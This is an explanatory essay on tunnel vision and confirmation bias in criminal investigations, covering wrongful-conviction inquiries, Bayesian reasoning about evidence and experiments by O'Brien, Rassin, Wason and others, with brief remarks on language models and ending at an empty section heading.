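# Tunnel vision and confirmation bias in criminal investigations, and in AI agents that infer wrongdoing

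## What tunnel vision is and how wrongful convictions reveal it

In criminal justice, tunnel vision is an overly narrow focus on one suspect or theory that distorts how investigators gather and judge information. Police officers, forensic scientists, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges can all fall into it, seldom out of malice. Several Canadian inquiries into wrongful convictions have named it a leading cause. Psychologists study a closely related error called confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour an existing belief.

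In *Tunnel Vision*, the Public Prosecution Service of Canada defines the term more strictly than everyday usage does, as "a single-minded and overly narrow focus on a particular investigative or prosecutorial theory" that unreasonably colours how someone evaluates information and acts on it. Focusing on one person is therefore not an error in itself, since every successful investigation ends that way. The definition does not explain how to tell, at the time, that the focus has become unreasonable.

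*Understanding Tunnel Vision*, a later chapter from the Public Prosecution Service of Canada, distinguishes tunnel vision from confirmation bias. Tunnel vision narrows an investigation to a single target, while confirmation bias leads investigators to accept evidence that supports their theory and undervalue the rest. One can occur without the other. A detective might judge the evidence against her only suspect fairly but never ask who else could have done it. A colleague with three suspects might interpret every ambiguous piece of evidence as pointing to one of them. Rossmo (2021), in *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation*, adds that psychologists have not defined tunnel vision well, whereas confirmation bias has an operational definition and is easier to study.

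Both errors can set in very early. Less than 24 hours after Catherine Carroll's body was found in Newfoundland, the main investigator had concluded that her son, Gregory Parsons, had murdered her. Police found his demeanour suspicious, relied on contradictory hearsay, and ignored evidence that did not fit. According to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's summary of his 2006 inquiry, Commissioner Lamer said a common feature of tunnel vision is "to treat innocuous evidence as incriminating".

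*The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (Findley and Scott, 2006) traces tunnel vision to three sources. The first is ordinary cognition, since people in any setting find it hard to stay open-minded. The second is institutional pressure, which makes this worse because the adversary system can push police and prosecutors to pursue a particular suspect too soon or too zealously. The third is that some rules and training require or teach tunnel vision. For example, many police forces use the Reid interrogation technique, which starts from the premise that an interrogator can break a suspect down until he confesses. Some rules of evidence also keep exculpatory evidence (evidence that points away from a suspect's guilt) out of the trial, and teaching people about cognitive bias does not change those rules.

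Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, can now do some of an investigator's reading, and people can also ask them to reason about evidence. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by searching files or sending email. Wrongful convictions are evidence of tunnel vision only in human investigators, so any claim that AI systems share it needs separate testing.

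### From first report to charge

Most investigations are short because the victim names the offender, a patrol officer makes an arrest, or police stop for lack of leads. Rossmo divides harder investigations into evidence, suspects and proof of guilt.

The police start gathering evidence when someone reports a crime or they discover one themselves. Officers search the scene, canvass the neighbourhood and interview witnesses. They then have to evaluate how likely each item of evidence is to be accurate and analyse what it would imply if it were. They also collect the names of possible suspects, largely from the public and from official records, and a serious crime by a stranger can produce thousands. Detectives rank the names by description, past behaviour and address, and check the top ones for motive, means and opportunity. Proof has to come from a witness, a confession or physical evidence.

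Charging is the last step in an investigation. In British Columbia, prosecutors decide whether a prosecution goes ahead, while in places without such screening they review a charge only after the police have laid it. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada notes that prosecutors typically receive a developed file full of evidence against the accused, and they do not usually see material that implicates anyone else.

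Real cases rarely keep to this order, because tips pour in before the laboratory has reported or anyone has finished the canvass. At any moment some account of who did what guides the next step, and that account is the working theory. Rossmo's main worry is a premature shift from an evidence-based investigation, in which detectives are still establishing what happened, to a suspect-based one, in which they think they know and gather evidence for the prosecution. This is early commitment: settling on one explanation before the available evidence has separated it from its rivals. (Psychologists have run experiments on what an early suspect does to later judgments.)

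Gail Miller was murdered in Saskatoon in January 1969, and the crime laboratory overlooked semen stains on her uniform. Police checked 208 suspects and at first considered a serial rapist active in the neighbourhood, but a trail of items from Miller's purse led towards a house that David Milgaard, a 16-year-old passing through town, had visited on the morning of the murder. Police then pressed his companions for proof until one of them, after a night in jail, said that she had seen him stab Miller. Milgaard spent 23 years in prison. In 1997 DNA from the overlooked stains matched Larry Fisher, the serial rapist, who had lived in the basement of that house.

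### How far evidence should move a belief

To call a judgment distorted, one needs some idea of what an undistorted one would look like. Bayes' rule provides a standard. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds of guilt = prior odds of guilt × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the base rate, which is how common guilt is in the group examined, before considering any specific evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if they are innocent. A ratio above 1 counts towards guilt, a ratio below 1 counts towards innocence, and a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't favour either.

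Rossmo illustrates this with a burglar whom a witness describes as a white man in a black T-shirt and jeans. He gives no numbers, so these are invented. Suppose 100 men were close enough to have done it, and one of them did. The base rate is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. There is a 90 percent chance that the burglar fits the description when police see him (he might have changed his clothes), and 30 percent of the innocent men fit it too. If police stop a man who fits, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, the odds that he is the burglar become 3 to 99, and the probability of guilt is just under 3 percent.

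Suppose the witness instead describes a purple Berlin Philharmonic T-shirt and a Sasquatch tattoo on the forearm, which perhaps one innocent man in a thousand would match. The ratio is then 900, the odds are 900 to 99, and the probability of guilt is about 90 percent. The suspect fits both descriptions equally well, and the probability is higher only because fewer innocent people would fit the second. Rossmo reports that detectives in some wrongful convictions considered whether the evidence matched the suspect but not how common it was.

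The probability also needs a separate correction for the witness's reliability. If there is an even chance that the witness is wrong, Rossmo's formula averages the probabilities before and after the evidence, which lowers the 90 percent to about 46 percent.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 can look damning to people who already believe a suspect is guilty. At Guy Paul Morin's trial for the murder of Christine Jessop, the nine-year-old who lived next door, the prosecution argued that his absence from her funeral showed a guilty conscience. Yet the police had watched the funeral in case the killer came. If attending and staying away both count as signs of guilt, neither is evidence of it. DNA testing cleared Morin, and a provincial inquiry later called the funeral argument "worthless evidence".

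### How wrongful convictions come to light

A wrongful conviction looks like any other conviction until someone reopens the case. Since the late 1980s, DNA testing has made this possible on a large scale, but *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould, Carrano and colleagues, 2012) points out that few crime scenes hold enough biological material for it. Other cases depend on evidence that lawyers find. Subramanyam Vedam spent more than 40 years in a Pennsylvania prison before his legal team found material that undermined a key witness, along with mistakes in the state's analysis of the victim's bullet wounds. He was exonerated in October 2025.

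It is one of 97 exonerations that the National Registry of Exonerations, a university project that records such cases across the United States, had found for 2025 by April 6, 2026, according to the Registry's annual report, quoted in Levy's *April 14* (2026). The total is the lowest in any of its annual reports since the one for 2013, which counted 87. It will rise, as the 2024 total did when the Registry found eleven more exonerations after first reporting 147. In 31 of the 97 cases there had been no crime, for instance because investigators had mistaken an accident or suicide for one. False or misleading forensic evidence played a part in 39. The people in the original 2024 count had lost an average of 13.5 years each, according to the Registry's *April 2025 newsletter* (2025).

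These totals depend on how many wrongful convictions are discovered as well as how many occur. In 2024, according to Davis Vanguard's *Annual Report Reveals Trends in Exonerations, Misconduct, and Racial Disparities*, innocence organisations took part in 53 cases, conviction integrity units (teams in prosecutors' offices that re-examine old cases) in 62, and both together in 22. In 2022 the Registry counted 105 drug exonerations, 99 of them in Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. Nobody knows the true rate of wrongful conviction, but Gould and colleagues cite an estimate of five percent for homicide and sexual assault cases in Virginia between 1973 and 1987. Martin (2004), in *Lessons about Justice from the "Laboratory" of Wrongful Convictions*, suspects that less serious cases are even more vulnerable to shortcuts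 and bias than the notorious ones that fill the literature.

Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024* lists the contributing factors in that year's cases: perjury or false accusation in 72 percent, official misconduct in 71, inadequate defence in 33, bad forensic evidence in 29, mistaken identification in 26 and false confession in 15. Tunnel vision is not on the list. A false confession is documented, but nobody writes down the suspects a detective never considered, so someone has to reconstruct the investigation to find tunnel vision.

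### Fifty failed investigations

Rossmo and Pollock (2018), in *Case Deconstruction of Criminal Investigative Failures*, analyzed the causes of 50 failed investigations. They started with 275 failures, scored each from 0 to 5 for how much information was available and for the level of agreement that the investigation had failed, and kept the 50 with the highest averages. These included 43 wrongful convictions, three wrongful arrests, two unsolved crimes that police should have solved, one failure to arrest and one crime that police had ignored. Forty-five of the 50 cases involved murder. For each case, two researchers, at least one of them an experienced major-crime investigator, reviewed trial transcripts, inquiry reports, interviews and press coverage, listed the most important causes and mapped how those causes contributed to one another.

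They identified 363 causes, about seven per case. Confirmation bias was the most common, with 37 entries, followed by tunnel vision with 24 and a high-profile crime or media attention with 23. Some form of cognitive bias appeared in 86 percent of the cases. Confirmation bias was a direct cause of the failure 22 times and tunnel vision only five, so tunnel vision was mostly an indirect cause. Often, a horrible, much-reported murder led to a rush to judgment, then to tunnel vision and confirmation bias, and finally to a failure in handling the evidence. In the case of Michael Morton, investigators decided too soon that he was guilty, interpreted innocuous events as evidence of his guilt, and did not pursue important leads.

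I would not lean hard on the ranking.

The researchers chose these cases because they had failed, and favoured those where the failure was least disputed. They also knew the outcome of each case. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once one knows that it happened, affects reviewers as well as detectives. The lead to Larry Fisher stands out today, but in 1969 he was one possibility among many. A second reader protects against one person's quirks, but also knows the outcome. The categories overlap too, since confirmation bias and tunnel vision appeared together in 20 cases and "rush to judgment" is listed separately. Rossmo and Pollock accept that such work is somewhat subjective, and say that "contributing factor" would have been more precise than "cause".

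The design lacks a comparison group. Suppose confirmation bias appears in three out of four failed investigations. If it also appears in three out of four investigations that caught the right person, finding it in a case file is no evidence of a wrongful conviction, because the likelihood ratio is 1. The 50 cases help estimate the numerator of that ratio but not the denominator, and detectives who settle early on the right suspect attract no inquiry. Rossmo and Pollock acknowledge that because researchers rarely study non-failures, they have little idea how often the same circumstances lead to a good outcome.

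### Convictions and near misses

Gould and colleagues did build a comparison group, but they used it to answer a different question, which was what distinguishes innocent defendants who are convicted from those who are not. They studied 460 innocent people indicted by American states for violent felonies, in cases from 1980 to 2012. Of these, 260 were convicted and later exonerated. The other 200 were "near misses", who were acquitted or had their charges dismissed because they were innocent. Each case needed both an official acknowledgment of innocence and evidence of innocence that would convince a reasonable person. Using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of an outcome while the others stay fixed, the researchers found ten factors that separated the two groups.

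| Factor | Average change in the probability of wrongful conviction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Defendant's age (oldest compared with youngest) | −65 |
| State's use of the death penalty (highest compared with lowest) | +27 |
| Strong prosecution case | −25 |
| Strong defence case | −24 |
| Eyewitness who misidentified the defendant on purpose | −20 |
| Prosecution withheld evidence | +19 |
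| Defendant had a criminal history | +19 |
| Lying by someone other than an eyewitness | +16 |
| Error in forensic evidence | +14 |
| Family member testified for the defence | +13 |

False confessions and police error, often cited as causes of wrongful conviction, were common among the innocent people who were convicted, but about as common among the near misses. They probably help explain why innocent people are charged, but they do not explain why some of those people then lose at trial. A study of exonerations alone could not have separated causes of charges from causes of conviction, because it would have included no near misses.

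The most surprising result is that a weak prosecution case made wrongful conviction more likely. This could be an artefact if officials admit a mistake after conviction only when the case was weak to begin with. Gould and colleagues doubt this, partly because police and prosecutors had also invested heavily in a number of the near misses. They prefer an expert panel's explanation that prosecutors who are sure of a defendant's guilt but lack proof strengthen the case by other means, such as using an informant, and fail to recognise or hand over exculpatory evidence.

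That panel is also the source of the study's claim about tunnel vision, which was not a variable in the regression. Its twelve members, who included prosecutors, retired judges, a defence attorney, a police sergeant and a forensic scientist, met for two days in 2012 to discuss 39 of the cases, 20 convictions and 19 near misses. Without knowing the statistical results, they identified most of the same factors and added tunnel vision to explain why one error so often led to the next. Their judgment was informed, and they could compare the convictions with the near misses. But they knew that every defendant was innocent, so hindsight could also have affected their judgment.

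The study also includes no guilty defendants, so it cannot show whether tunnel vision is rarer in investigations that reach the right answer. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting and Preventing Wrongful Convictions* notes that the researchers did not examine how innocent people enter the system. Gould and colleagues suggest that future work compare exonerated defendants with convicted defendants who have not been exonerated, though the latter group would include an unknown number of innocent people.

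## How the first suspect becomes the working theory

An innocent person has to become a suspect before anyone can charge them, and the reason for the initial suspicion is often slight.

### Who comes into focus first

Detectives usually start with the people closest to the victim. Mississippi juries convicted Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer of murdering two young girls in separate cases. Each man had been involved with the victim's mother, and police treated them as the usual suspects, according to the Innocence Project's *What Is Cognitive Bias and How Does It Contribute to Wrongful Conviction*. Both men were innocent. Police had briefly suspected the real murderer in both original investigations but moved on (Meterko, Cooper and colleagues, 2017, *Criminal Investigations, Cognitive Bias, and Wrongful Convictions*).

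A criminal record or a bad reputation can also make someone an early suspect. The Innocence Project notes that residents of some neighbourhoods have disproportionate contact with the criminal legal system, so their photographs are more likely to appear in the books of mugshots that police show to eyewitnesses. If the police have never arrested the real offender, the book won't include that person's photograph, and anyone the witness picks will be the wrong person.

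Detectives get other names from tips. A caller with a grudge or a hunch points them to a particular person, whereas they still have to match a fibre or a footprint to somebody.

Behaviour that seems odd to an officer is probably the weakest reason to suspect someone. Commissioner Lamer, whom the Public Prosecution Service of Canada quotes on the Parsons case, said that treating meaningless demeanour as proof of guilt is itself "proof of tunnel vision". Bereaved people behave in many ways, and unless murderers act strangely much more often than innocent relatives do, the likelihood ratio of strange behaviour is close to 1.

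Experience can suggest a suspect too. *A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) describes research on how experts recognise patterns. A veteran firefighter may sense that a routine-looking fire is dangerous without knowing why, and a prosecutor may likewise see a killing as domestic or drug-related without working through the alternatives. Sometimes the first theory is only that a crime took place. Ivar Fahsing and Karl Ask, who study detectives' decisions, asked police recruits to explain an ambiguous disappearance, and the recruits strongly favoured criminal explanations.

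All of these can be fair reasons to look at someone first, and the first suspect doesn't always remain the main one. In one experiment, police officers who saw exculpatory evidence before incriminating evidence ended up less convinced of guilt, which suggests that first impressions last. But in other experiments, with students, later evidence sometimes counted for more. Something besides the order of events has to keep investigators focused on the first suspect.

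### From a name to a theory

Investigators may stick with their first suspect partly because they have taken a position. According to research that O'Brien reviews, people who have stated an opinion mostly use further reasoning to support it and seldom reconsider it. In one experiment she cites, administrators who had to justify an earlier policy to a sceptical board were more reluctant than others to admit a mistake or write off what they had already spent. A detective who has told the victim's family that the suspect is guilty is in much the same position.

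O'Brien compares a criminal charge to a doctor's preliminary diagnosis, which guides how the doctor seeks and interprets new information. The prosecutor must also persuade other people that the charge is correct.

An arrest is a more public step than a private opinion, so one might expect it to close down the search for other explanations. Fahsing and Ask tested this twice and found little. In their 2016 study, participants who read that police had made an arrest did not produce significantly fewer hypotheses than those who read the case without it. In 2017 the arrest did go with fewer hypotheses among police recruits, but the difference was small enough to be chance. I don't think this clears arrests of blame. In the 2016 study the arrest was a single sentence in a case file, and reading about an arrest is a long way from making one. (How police question someone they have arrested is a separate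 matter.)

Publicity puts pressure on investigators to name a suspect quickly, as it often did in the 50 failed investigations that Rossmo and Pollock studied. Experiments on a related factor, the seriousness of the crime, have had mixed results. Eric Rassin and colleagues found that law students' preference for incriminating evidence grew with the severity of the crime, but O'Brien found no clear effect of severity on confirmation bias.

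In an interview with Åbo Akademi University, Ask said that the detectives investigating the 1986 murder of Swedish prime minister Olof Palme had favourite theories and pursued one after another. He thinks investigators should instead pursue many lines of inquiry from the first day, because the chances of solving a crime shrink as time passes.

### Naming a suspect halfway through

O'Brien's experiments are the most direct test of the effect of committing to a suspect. She wrote a mock homicide file with photographic line-ups, ballistics reports, an affidavit for a search warrant and interviews with 22 witnesses, and told participants it came from a real case.

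Early in the file, the evidence points to Bill Briggs. The victim had fired him several months before, and he has a minor criminal record and no alibi. A shop clerk hesitantly identifies him as the man who bought cigarettes three blocks from the victim's home, 15 minutes before the supposed time of the shooting. Other people with a motive, such as an ex-girlfriend, have alibis.

The evidence in the second half of the file is more mixed. Police find an unregistered gun of the right calibre in Briggs's apartment, and the clerk picks him out again, from a live line-up. But the shooting probably happened an hour later than police had thought, which weakens the other people's alibis and makes the cigarettes less relevant. The clerk remembers a goatee, which Briggs never wore. Police find about $1,100 worth of cocaine in the victim's bedroom, and a man who doesn't look like Briggs tries to pawn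 items similar to those missing from the house. The victim's nephew has a gambling problem and stands to inherit half of a considerable fortune.

In the naming experiments, which used a file of this kind, O'Brien asked some participants halfway through who they thought had done it. Nearly all of them named the obvious suspect, according to a blog post about an early draft by O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth, *The Butler Did It, of Course!* Another suspect had emerged by the end of the file, but these participants still tended to suspect the first one.

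The blog post calls the later suspect, the nephew, stronger, but O'Brien describes him only as plausible. If he is merely plausible, sticking with Briggs could be the right answer. O'Brien avoided this problem by comparing participants who named a suspect early with participants who named no one. Both groups read the same evidence, so any difference between them has to come from the naming, whoever the murderer was. The comparison covered what they remembered, how they interpreted ambiguous evidence, which inquiries they wanted to pursue and whom they finally thought guilty. Participants who had named a suspect early were more biased towards confirming that person's guilt.

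She also tested two ways of undoing the effect. Some participants named a suspect and then had to argue that the person could be innocent. On several measures, they were about as biased as participants who had never named a suspect. Others had to name two additional suspects, and they were just as biased as participants who had named only one.

The second result is a little surprising, because thinking of other suspects seems an obvious remedy for tunnel vision. It may fail because people can add two names to a list without finding anything wrong with the case against the main suspect. More recently, *What happened and what proves you wrong* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar brief instructions improved reasoning about police investigations, but leaves open whether the conclusions become more accurate.

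### Expecting to persuade someone

In *A Recipe for Bias*, O'Brien kept the Briggs file and changed what participants expected to happen afterwards. She randomly assigned 123 students to four groups. One group expected to record a five-minute argument that others would rate for persuasiveness. Another expected an interview about whether they had used the right investigative procedures, and a third expected one about whether they had reached the right answer. The control group simply read the file. Halfway through, everyone had to name a suspect and give reasons.

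O'Brien measured bias in several ways. Participants:

- rated their agreement with 14 general statements before and after reading, such as whether someone angry about being fired would cool off after a month;
- took a 36-item true-or-false memory test;
- chose three inquiries from a list of 25, eight of which were about Briggs;
- chose four further police reports to read out of eight;
- explained what they made of four items of evidence that were ambiguous or raised doubts about his guilt.

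The groups differed on three of these measures:

| Expected to be judged on | Participants | Effect of the four doubtful items (−2 = less sure of guilt, +2 = more sure) | Inquiries about Briggs, out of three | Average shift of opinion towards guilt, per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 20 | −0.76 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Right answer | 42 | −0.65 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| Right procedure | 33 | −0.57 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
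| Persuasiveness | 28 | −0.16 | 1.54 | 0.25 |

Someone choosing inquiries at random would pick an average of about 0.96 about Briggs, so the control group showed little preference about whether to investigate him, unlike the persuaders. On average, the doubtful items still made the persuaders slightly less sure that Briggs was guilty. They mostly gave this evidence very little weight, rather than turning it against him.

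The second experiment had 96 paid participants and offered a $50 gift certificate to whoever best met their assigned goal. This time nobody had to name a suspect. Participants who expected to persuade others again proposed more inquiries about Briggs, and their memories, opinions and requests for reports showed the same pattern, though on fewer measures than before. So a person can start building a case without declaring a suspect.

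Asking people to focus on good procedure made no difference in either experiment. O'Brien cautions against concluding much from this, because the instructions may not have made anyone feel accountable, and people without training may not know what good procedure is. Both experiments are also limited because the participants were young (average age about 19 in the first and 23 in the second) and their careers didn't depend on the answer. She expects professionals to be at least as vulnerable, since managers, doctors and research psychologists all show confirmation bias in their own work, but she says this still needs testing.

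### Settling early in a simulated murder

Participants in O'Brien's experiments read a prepared file. In *Identifying Hypothesis Confirmation Behaviors in a Simulated Murder Investigation* (Wastell, Weeks and colleagues, 2012), students investigated a murder on a computer, choosing for themselves what to look at and then naming a culprit. The simulation had a correct answer, so the researchers could compare students who solved the murder with those who did not.

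In the first study, unsuccessful participants stored more confirming than non-confirming information, while successful participants did not. Looking for information that confirmed the preferred theory did not distinguish the two groups. In the second study, unsuccessful participants tended to settle on a suspect early and then collect information that supported the choice. Successful participants considered several suspects for longer and looked at a wider range of information.

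This fits O'Brien's findings, but it is weaker evidence about cause because participants decided for themselves whether to settle early. Those who did may have been less careful in general, or less interested, and might have failed anyway. The result also depends on whether the designers of the murder game made the obvious suspect guilty, in which case players who go with him win quickly. One would need to know how often the obvious suspect is guilty in real cases before concluding that detectives should wait longer to settle on a suspect.

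### Time pressure

Detectives also have to work faster than they would like. Ask and Pär Anders Granhag gave 49 criminal investigators (Ask, 2006) a homicide case that implied a suspect's guilt but left room for another explanation. The investigators then judged a witness who either supported or contradicted the main hypothesis. Those working under time pressure were more inclined to stick with their initial beliefs and were less influenced by the evidence.

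Investigators with a high need for cognitive closure, a strong preference for a firm answer over an open question, were less likely to adjust their view of the case to fit the witness's account.

Time pressure can also limit how many explanations people think of in the first place. Alison, Doran and colleagues start from this premise in *The effects of subjective time pressure and individual differences on hypotheses generation*. They had police officers work through a computer-based rape investigation, 35 of them under time pressure, to test whether experience or mental ability changes the effect. An organisation may get a similar result without a deadline. In a later experiment by Ask and colleagues, a focus on efficiency instead of thoroughness led police participants to process evidence more superficially.

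Some of this may be rational. A detective who only had time to skim a witness statement has learned less from it than one who studied it, and should probably change her mind less. The danger is that she never goes back to it, because by then she has a working theory and a lot of other work to do.

### The case for starting with the obvious suspect

In a 2008 chapter, the psychologists Brent Snook and Richard Cullen argued that critics had treated tunnel vision unfairly. They said police officers cannot realistically investigate every possible suspect and look for evidence both for and against each one. According to the idea of bounded rationality, people with limited time and information have to rely on heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore some of the available information. Snook and Cullen also objected that critics were calling for the removal of tunnel vision when nobody had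 done empirical research on it in criminal investigations.

If the obvious suspect usually is the offender, then checking the most likely person first, and stopping if the evidence is good enough, will solve most cases with little effort. O'Brien partly agrees. She notes that such simple strategies often work well with little mental effort, and that a one-sided view of the evidence is "hardly irrational" if most people whom prosecutors charge are guilty. Gathering more information can also do harm. Coral Dando and Thomas Ormerod, who studied the decision logs that British police keep in serious cases, describe a public appeal that delayed an investigation by bringing in many false leads.

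In the same logs, senior officers generated more hypotheses early on than inexperienced ones, and switched between hypotheses both early and late. If early focus were simply what skilled people do under constraint, one might have expected the reverse.

I think Snook and Cullen are right that detectives should start with the obvious suspect, but that their argument gives detectives much less reason to stay with that suspect. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 murders, each with five plausible suspects, one of whom is guilty. The obvious suspect did it in 70 of them. Detectives begin by checking that person's alibi, movements and belongings. The check clears 90 percent of innocent suspects and 10 percent of guilty ones. Some detectives act on the result, and others keep the first suspect whatever they find.

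| First suspect | Detectives who act on the check | Detectives who never drop the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, and kept | 63 | 70 |
| Guilty, but dropped | 7 | 0 |
| Innocent, but kept | 3 | 30 |
| Innocent, and dropped | 27 | 0 |

Starting with one person causes at most three wrong accusations here. In those three cases the check fails to clear an innocent suspect, and detectives who had compared all five people might have noticed that somebody else fitted too. Being unable to drop the first suspect causes another 27 wrong accusations.

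The shortcut also saves a lot of work. Checking everyone in every case takes 500 checks. Checking only the obvious suspect takes 100, and if detectives then check all four other people in each of the 34 cases where they dropped the first, the total rises to 236. If they check those four in turn and accuse the first one whom the check does not clear, they will accuse about seven more innocent people. That brings the total to roughly 10 wrong accusations, compared with 30 for detectives who never drop the first suspect.

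Detectives who stubbornly ignore the check do keep the seven guilty suspects it wrongly clears. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the first suspect is guilty. At 90 cases in 100, ignoring the check keeps nine guilty people and nine innocent ones whom detectives would otherwise have dropped, so the total number of errors is the same either way. (Bayes' rule gives the same result, since odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 1/9 are even.) If the first suspect is guilty more often than that, ignoring the check leads to fewer errors. But most people would consider accusing an innocent person worse than letting a guilty one go for the time being. If it is ten times worse, the first suspect would have to be guilty in about 99 cases out of 100 before ignoring the check became the better choice. Detectives can also return to someone they dropped too soon.

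I don't know the real percentages, and they surely differ between a killing at home and a killing by a stranger. I worry more that the calculation treats starting with a suspect and being able to drop that suspect as separate choices. In practice, a detective who starts with Briggs, spends two weeks on him and tells her superintendent may find him harder to give up. O'Brien's experiments suggest that this is not inevitable, because participants who argued against their own choice of suspect ended up no more biased than those who had never made one. Ninety percent accuracy is also a generous assumption for a check carried out by a detective who already believes she knows the answer.

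## How a belief in guilt shapes the search for evidence and its reading

A detective who already suspects someone can make mistakes both in choosing what to check and in interpreting what she finds, even if she is honest. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) contrasts lawyers, who build a one-sided case on purpose, with people who build one without noticing, and he uses the term "confirmation bias" mostly for the second kind of case-building. People show this bias even when they have no stake in the answer, and the best-known demonstration uses only numbers.

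### Wason's number task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and told them that the triplet fitted a rule. To find the rule, they could propose other triplets, and he told them each time whether the new one fitted. Nickerson reports that people typically guessed a rule, such as "successive even numbers", and then proposed only triplets that fitted their guess. If the real rule is "any three numbers in increasing order", a game might go like this:

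| Triplet proposed | Answer that the guess predicts | Actual answer | What happens to the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| 20-22-24 | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| 100-102-104 | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| 3-5-7 | No | Yes | Refuted |

Most players never try anything like the fourth triplet. A player who stops after the third has heard only "yes" and announces the wrong rule. Thirty more triplets of the same kind would not help, because successive even numbers always increase.

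It is hard to tell from the triplets alone what a player was trying to do. As Wetherick pointed out in 1962, someone who proposes 3-5-7 may believe that the rule is "numbers increasing by two" and hope for a yes. Someone else may propose it to get rid of the idea that the numbers must be even. The same goes for a detective who requests a suspect's phone records, since she may want to place him at the scene or to rule him out. (Researchers have since given Wason's task to language models too.)

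### When a test that should succeed can fail

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that psychologists had judged Wason's players too harshly. They called the players' habit positive testing, which means checking cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. Such a test can refute the hypothesis, because the answer may be no. It fails to do so in Wason's game only because everything that fits the usual guess also fits the broader rule.

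Suppose the rule were instead "successive even numbers below 10". The player again guesses "successive even numbers", proposes 8-10-12, hears "no", and has to drop the guess after one try. Triplets that break the guess, such as 3-5-7 or 9-4-2, cannot expose the error, because they also break the rule and so always get the "no" the player expects. Where the guess and the rule overlap only partly, triplets that fit the guess and triplets that break it can both expose the error.

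Positive testing works particularly well when the thing sought is rare, as a murderer is. Suppose there are 100 possible offenders and detectives have settled on one, with a 30 percent chance that they are wrong. A perfect test of their suspect has a 30 percent chance of revealing a mistake. A perfect test of one of the other 99, picked at random, has only about a 0.3 percent chance, because it reveals the mistake only if that person is the murderer. So it is sensible for a detective to concentrate her tests on her main suspect, provided the tests could show that she is wrong.

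Many tests of a suspect's guilt can't weaken the theory that he is guilty, or can weaken it only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory would find the suspect's DNA on the victim's clothes in 60 percent of cases if he is guilty and 1 percent if he is innocent. Finding it multiplies the odds of guilt by 60, and not finding it cuts them by more than half. Suppose also that neighbours would call 70 percent of guilty men strange and 60 percent of innocent ones. If they call the suspect strange, the odds rise by a sixth, and if they don't, the odds fall by a quarter. The theory predicts a positive answer in both cases, but only the DNA test could weaken it much.

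Nickerson reviews research in which people, like Rossmo's detectives, ask only whether a finding fits their hypothesis. He reports that Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom attribute much of what researchers call confirmation bias to this mistake. If they are right, many biased detectives are simply failing to ask how likely the finding would be if the suspect were innocent, which is the other half of the likelihood ratio.

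### Choosing lines of inquiry

*Let's find the evidence* (Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers, 2010) reports three studies in which participants read a case file and then selected further police investigations, some likely to confirm the suspect's guilt and others likely to undermine it. In the first study, participants' initial view of the suspect's guilt guided their selections. The preference for incriminating investigations grew with both the strength of the evidence in the file and the severity of the crime. In the third study, choosing incriminating investigations was associated with more convictions.

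Overall, though, incriminating inquiries made up about half of the participants' choices or less. This is fairly weak support for the idea that people automatically try to prove guilt. The studies do support a narrower claim, that the more someone suspects a person, the more lopsided the search becomes.

In *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, Rassin (2020) gave 105 Dutch criminal trial judges a longer version of the file. In the case it described, a young man made a witty reply to an insult in the street, and soon afterwards someone attacked him from behind. The file included a confession by the man who had insulted him and an identification by the victim's girlfriend, but it also reported that an eyewitness recognised nobody in a photo line-up.

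Rassin randomly assigned the judges to read one of two versions of this file. In the mild version, the victim had temporary amnesia, and the suspect was mentally healthy, had a trustworthy-looking face and had committed one minor offence as a child. In the harsh version, the victim had permanent symptoms of brain damage, and the suspect was a psychopath with an untrustworthy-looking face and three earlier assaults. The harsh version also put the exonerating evidence later in the file. None of these differences is legal proof that the suspect committed the attack, yet 62 percent of the judges who read the harsh version convicted him, compared with 32 percent of those who read the mild one.

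The judges could then order as many further inquiries as they liked from a list of 18, half of them incriminating and half exonerating.

| Group of judges | Number | Incriminating inquiries chosen, on average | Exonerating inquiries chosen, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mild file | 50 | 1.98 | 1.44 |
| Read the harsh file | 55 | 2.67 | 1.13 |
| Acquitted the suspect | 55 | 2.35 | 1.75 |
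| Convicted the suspect | 50 | 2.34 | 0.76 |

Judges who convicted ordered fewer than half as many checks that might have cleared the defendant as judges who acquitted, but they did not look any harder for incriminating evidence. O'Brien's mock investigators, by contrast, asked for more inquiries about their suspect when they expected to have to persuade someone.

The comparison by verdict is hard to interpret because the judges chose their own verdicts. A judge who distrusts the confession has a reason both to acquit and to ask how the police obtained it, so the doubt may explain both. The comparison by file is more reliable because the files were randomly assigned. The harsh file led to more incriminating inquiries, while the drop in exonerating ones was small enough to be due to chance. The judges never learned what any inquiry found, so the study cannot show whether a one-sided search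 leads to more wrong verdicts.

Klayman and Ha's argument also applies to the scoring, because an inquiry scored as "incriminating" might help to clear the suspect. The most popular of these was to test the clothes of the victim and his girlfriend for the suspect's DNA, which 66 percent of judges chose after the mild file and 95 percent after the harsh one. That is an excellent test if one suspects him, but it might also exonerate him. Rassin lists positive testing as a possible explanation for the results. The judges' lower interest in the interrogation after the harsh file is more worrying. Both files contained the same confession, but 56 percent of judges wanted to know whether the police had questioned the suspect properly after the mild file, compared with 33 percent after the harsh one.

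### Doubting the evidence that does not fit

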